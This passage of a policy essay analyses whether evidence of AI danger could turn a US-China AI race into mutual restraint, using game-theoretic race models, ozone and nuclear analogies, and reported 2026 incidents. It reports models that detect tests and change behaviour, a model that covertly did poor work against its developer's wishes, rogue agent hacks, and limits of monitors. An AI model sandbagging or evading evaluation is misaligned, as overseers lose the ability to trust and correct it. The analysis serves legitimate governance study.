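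Carl Sagan made a similar argument when he said that nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal. Leaders already expected retaliation for a first strike, so his finding added little to their fears. A government that wins an AI race faces no comparable punishment, so proof that winning would endanger it could matter more. But companies and armies gain from AI by using it every day, whereas a nuclear arsenal serves its purpose without being used in a war. With each new use, they would lose more by giving AI up.

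Researchers can also test AI systems, which they could not do with nuclear winter. But according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can tell a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly. Good results may therefore be less reassuring to a government, and a government that wants to continue can dismiss bad results as artificial.

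OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra comes closest to this kind of evidence, because the model worked against its developer's wishes without disclosing it. But poor work on some coding tasks is far less serious than a loss of control, and nobody can work out a row of the table from a difference of six percentage points.

### Damage from a class of systems

Fallout researchers could trace strontium-90 to nuclear tests because children had no other important source of it. Damage from AI usually has several possible causes. Régis and colleagues give the example of cyberattacks. Researchers may know that AI can help with some hacking tasks but be unable to estimate how many more attacks it will cause across an economy.

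Researchers might be able to estimate AI's share of a harm using event attribution, a method from climate science. Suppose a country's hospitals suffer 140 serious cyberattacks in a year, and researchers estimate that they would have suffered 100 without AI. AI would then account for 40 of the 140, or 29%. Climate scientists can make such estimates by using the laws of physics to simulate a world without human emissions, but nobody has an equally reliable model of what criminals would have done without AI, or of how many attacks AI has helped hospitals to stop.

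A single accident is easier to trace to the model that caused it, because a computer system may record each step that an agent took. To persuade a government to limit a whole class of models, researchers would also have to show that the fault comes from something those models share. The incidents at four companies suggest a shared fault, but they had different immediate causes, including mistakes in how people set up the tests.

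### Harm to the leading powers

The United States and China develop the most advanced AI, so evidence of harm to Americans and Chinese should influence policy more than evidence of harm elsewhere. The discovery of ozone loss over the northern hemisphere similarly showed that major CFC producers were themselves affected. No government could blame its ozone loss entirely on a rival's factories, because CFCs mix throughout the atmosphere, but governments may be able to blame a rival for harm from AI.

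An AI system usually has an identifiable maker. If a Chinese model helps criminals attack American banks, officials in Washington may decide to restrict chip exports to China rather than limit American models. Bessent reasoned in roughly this way about cyberattacks. A government would find it harder to respond with export controls if the evidence showed harm from its own country's systems, especially if researchers in the other country found the same fault in theirs.

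### A measurable danger threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that people cooperate to avoid a disaster when they know, within a narrow range, the threshold that triggers it. Scientists eventually found such a threshold for the Antarctic ozone hole, at about two parts per billion of chlorine. They could measure chlorine anywhere on Earth, and each molecule had the same effect regardless of who had produced it.

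OpenAI set its "Critical" threshold to decide when to add safeguards, and nobody has shown that harm rises abruptly at that point. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded only that Astra might have reached it. The framework for reviewing new models that US officials described to companies that month did not define how much national risk was enough to matter or which models were advanced enough to count, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

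Governments could instead limit the computing power that developers use in training, which is easier to measure. But developers keep getting more from the same computing power, so a fixed limit would allow more dangerous systems each year. The danger also depends on the defenses of banks, power grids and laboratories, so the safe limit could rise as well as fall. A threshold that shifts like this is much less useful to negotiators than one set by chemistry.

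### Safer systems at a low price

Evidence that AI safety measures are cheap could also change how a government ranks an agreement, as evidence about substitutes did for CFCs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. By comparison, experts had expected CFC substitutes to cost three to five times as much as CFCs.

The 20% figure leaves out the great expense and research delays that OpenAI also reported from moving work into more secure environments. In a race, the delays may matter more than the money. Safeguards also leave the dangerous product in use, whereas new chemicals replaced CFCs, so refrigerators that used them released no CFCs at all. A monitor reduces the danger only by the share of failures it catches.

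An AI company whose safeguards make it spend 20% more than its rivals has the same reason to want a common rule as a chemical producer that had invested in substitutes. If researchers could show that a safeguard reliably caught dangerous behavior, the companies already paying for it might support regulation. Governments could also accept a limit on unsafe systems without giving up the income from safe ones.

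### When proof of danger is also proof of power

Evidence that an AI system is dangerous often also shows that it is powerful, whereas studies of skin cancer never made CFCs more useful. At a large hacking contest in 2025, an AI agent finished among the best 5% of teams, according to AAP. Someone who protects hospitals and someone who plans cyberattacks would both take that result seriously, for opposite reasons. Similarly, an intelligence agency that learns of the cryptographic weaknesses OpenAI and Anthropic reported has reason to keep such models away from others and to want one itself.

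Suppose a finding raises the chance of losing control in the table above from 10% to 30%. That change alone turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But if the finding also shows that the system is twice as powerful, so that building alone is worth 20 and falling behind is worth −20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, with higher stakes. At 30%, building alone is now worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20, or 8, which is more than the 4 from joint restraint. The chance of losing control would have to exceed 40%, instead of 20%, before either state preferred joint restraint to building alone.

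Wilkinson and colleagues describe the same tension less formally. They write that political leaders see highly advanced AI both as a prize that could give one country an unmatched advantage and as a threat to the existence of the country that loses the race.

Evidence that AI models are unreliable is less likely to backfire than evidence that they are powerful. A general may want a model that can break into any network, but has little use for one that covertly does bad work on tasks that conflict with its values. Such evidence reduces the value of winning an AI race and raises the estimated danger. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra may do more to encourage restraint than a more dramatic demonstration of hacking, provided that governments believe the fault is common and hard to fix. If they expect the next version to be obedient, they have a reason to build it sooner.

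### What models of AI races predict

News about a rival's progress can also speed up a race or slow it down. In their 2016 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled development teams that can gain speed by giving up safety. A simple version with two teams works as follows:

1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. This is also its chance of avoiding a disaster if it finishes first.
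3. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the higher capability after subtracting its precautions.
4. Each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose a precaution level of 0.5. A team that lowered this to 0.49 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%, but would lower its chance of surviving a win by the same amount, so it would gain nothing.

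If both teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader can take only as much precaution as its lead allows. If it took more, the other team could overtake it by taking less. When capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average lead is one-third, so the chance of avoiding disaster falls from one-half to one-third. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that knowing more about capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous.

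The effect is different from the average when the lead is large. A team that learns it is 0.9 ahead can take almost full precautions, and does. Knowing about a large lead makes this race safer than not knowing, but a lead of more than 0.5 occurs only one time in four. By this reasoning, evidence that China is years behind should make American companies more careful, and evidence that it is close should make them less careful. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips, but he cited the American lead as a reason to protect it, not to give up some of it for safety.

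Hostility matters at least as much as information. If each team sees a rival's victory as halfway between its own victory and a disaster, teams that know nothing about capabilities take full precautions. Evidence that a disaster would be far worse than losing leads such teams to do the same, as long as it does not also make losing look worse.

*To Regulate or Not*, a 2020 paper by The Anh Han and colleagues, found that when a team can win supremacy in AI quickly, those who ignore safety are bound to win. When development takes longer, unsafe teams have more time to suffer setbacks. A discovery that powerful AI is close may therefore encourage teams to take risks, even if it convinces everyone that the subject is urgent.

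These models leave out much that matters to governments, including treaties, repeated contests and the chance to share the benefits. They also assume the winner takes everything. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August while its rivals were close behind, which a team in the first model would never do. But the pause was short, and the company may have expected to lose little.

### Would a warning shot help?

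Many people who worry about AI hope that a warning shot, a limited incident, will frighten governments into acting before a catastrophe. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction have become too serious to ignore. A crisis gives officials less time to delay, weakens those who would normally block a decision, and makes coordination look like a solution. They cite the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to international safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which governments created the Financial Stability Board and new rules for banks.

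These examples are less encouraging on a closer look. After Chernobyl, governments agreed to run nuclear power more safely and share information, but not to limit it. After the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, most of the change was in national agencies. The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people, and Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the disjointed global response as a cautionary tale. They acknowledge that crises often produce new rules, but not reliably good ones.

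Skeptics expect companies to patch the immediate fault, blame human error or misuse, and carry on until incidents seem normal. The events of 2026 offer a partial test, and all of this happened to some degree:

- OpenAI improved its isolation and monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, then resumed much of the work it had stopped.
- Anthropic's models had internet access during a test because someone had granted it by mistake. In Meta's case, an outside testing company had misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lieu.
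- Within about five months, enough incidents had occurred that commentators could mention four companies in a single sentence.

Yet the incidents led to more than patches. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a second company had interrupted its work. Members of Congress pushed harder to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause with his staff and hoped to coordinate it with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expected an agreement to be difficult. The channel between Washington and Beijing deals specifically with incidents, which suggests that trade and Taiwan were not the only motives for it.

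The incidents most likely changed what governments and companies were willing to discuss, but not yet how the United States or China ranked the possible outcomes. They did little lasting damage that the public could see, and a government could reasonably conclude that better testing would prevent the next one. An incident large enough to rule out that conclusion might be too large to contain, and it might also make the race worse if each government blamed the other or decided that only its own military could safely control such systems.

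### Evidence that only companies hold

Researchers anywhere could measure the ozone layer, but a few companies hold most of the evidence about advanced AI. The public learned how GPT-6 Astra behaved on safety tasks because OpenAI chose to publish the results. Exxon's unpublished climate forecasts show why governments should not rely on companies to publish what they find.

Companies may also have reasons to exaggerate the dangers of their models. A company that warns its model is too dangerous to release is also advertising the model's power, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more. Outsiders can't easily judge how much a company gives up when it slows down. In September, for example, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan while it was considering a safety pause. Its safety concerns may have been sincere, but the shortage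 could have meant that it would give up less by pausing.

Outside evaluators can reduce this problem. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and disputes. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These assessments are more independent than a company's own report but less independent than inspections by a public body with a legal right to enter.

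The evaluators' findings could influence American officials, who know the organizations and can question them. Chinese officials have less reason to trust reports about American models by groups working under agreements with an American company, just as the Pentagon distrusted Soviet studies of nuclear winter. An assurance game requires both governments to believe the danger is real. If scientists from both countries reproduced the same failure in their own systems, neither government would have to rely on the other's claims. Such work would also reveal something about each side's capabilities, which could be harmful if the two are close in capability, based on the first race model.

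### Acting before the evidence arrives

The main argument for acting early is that the evidence may come too late. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* makes this point directly to governments. The panel expects its next annual report to inform a meeting in May 2027, whereas OpenAI changed its view of Astra's cyber capability within weeks. Governments may not have as long to act on AI as they had on ozone. They took 13 years to move from the CFC hypothesis to the Montreal Protocol, and could still limit the damage because ozone depletion was slow.

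An early agreement might also be easier to reach, because a side that knows it is winning has more to give up. The race model also supports an early agreement, since two teams in the model take more precautions on average when they do not know who is ahead than when they do.

The first argument against an agreement is the harm a mistaken one could do. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. Negotiators in 2026 would have to guess which systems to limit and at what level, and a mistaken limit could delay medical or scientific benefits without preventing a disaster. Governments corrected the weak ozone limits of 1987 within three years, but they had already agreed on a procedure for revising them and could measure whether chlorine was rising. An AI treaty would also reward cheating if inspectors could not see inside data centers,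 and a country that complied might then face the most dangerous systems without comparable ones of its own.

This second objection is stronger against binding limits than against preparation. Régis and colleagues describe a guide for policymakers that recommends reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and staying able to adapt. Governments can do all of this without a reliable estimate of the probability of disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on unacceptable risks and give public safety institutes a formal role in a crisis. States could then adopt a treaty quickly when their preferences changed.

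The Chatham House plan makes drafting easier by leaving enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments are ready to approve a treaty. The United States and China disagree most about these issues, so a finished draft might omit the ones that have prevented an agreement. The two governments could make faster progress on the incident channel they have already accepted. If they defined which failures each must report, they would start to build a record that neither company publicity nor a rival's propaganda could provide, without first having to agree on how dangerous AI is.
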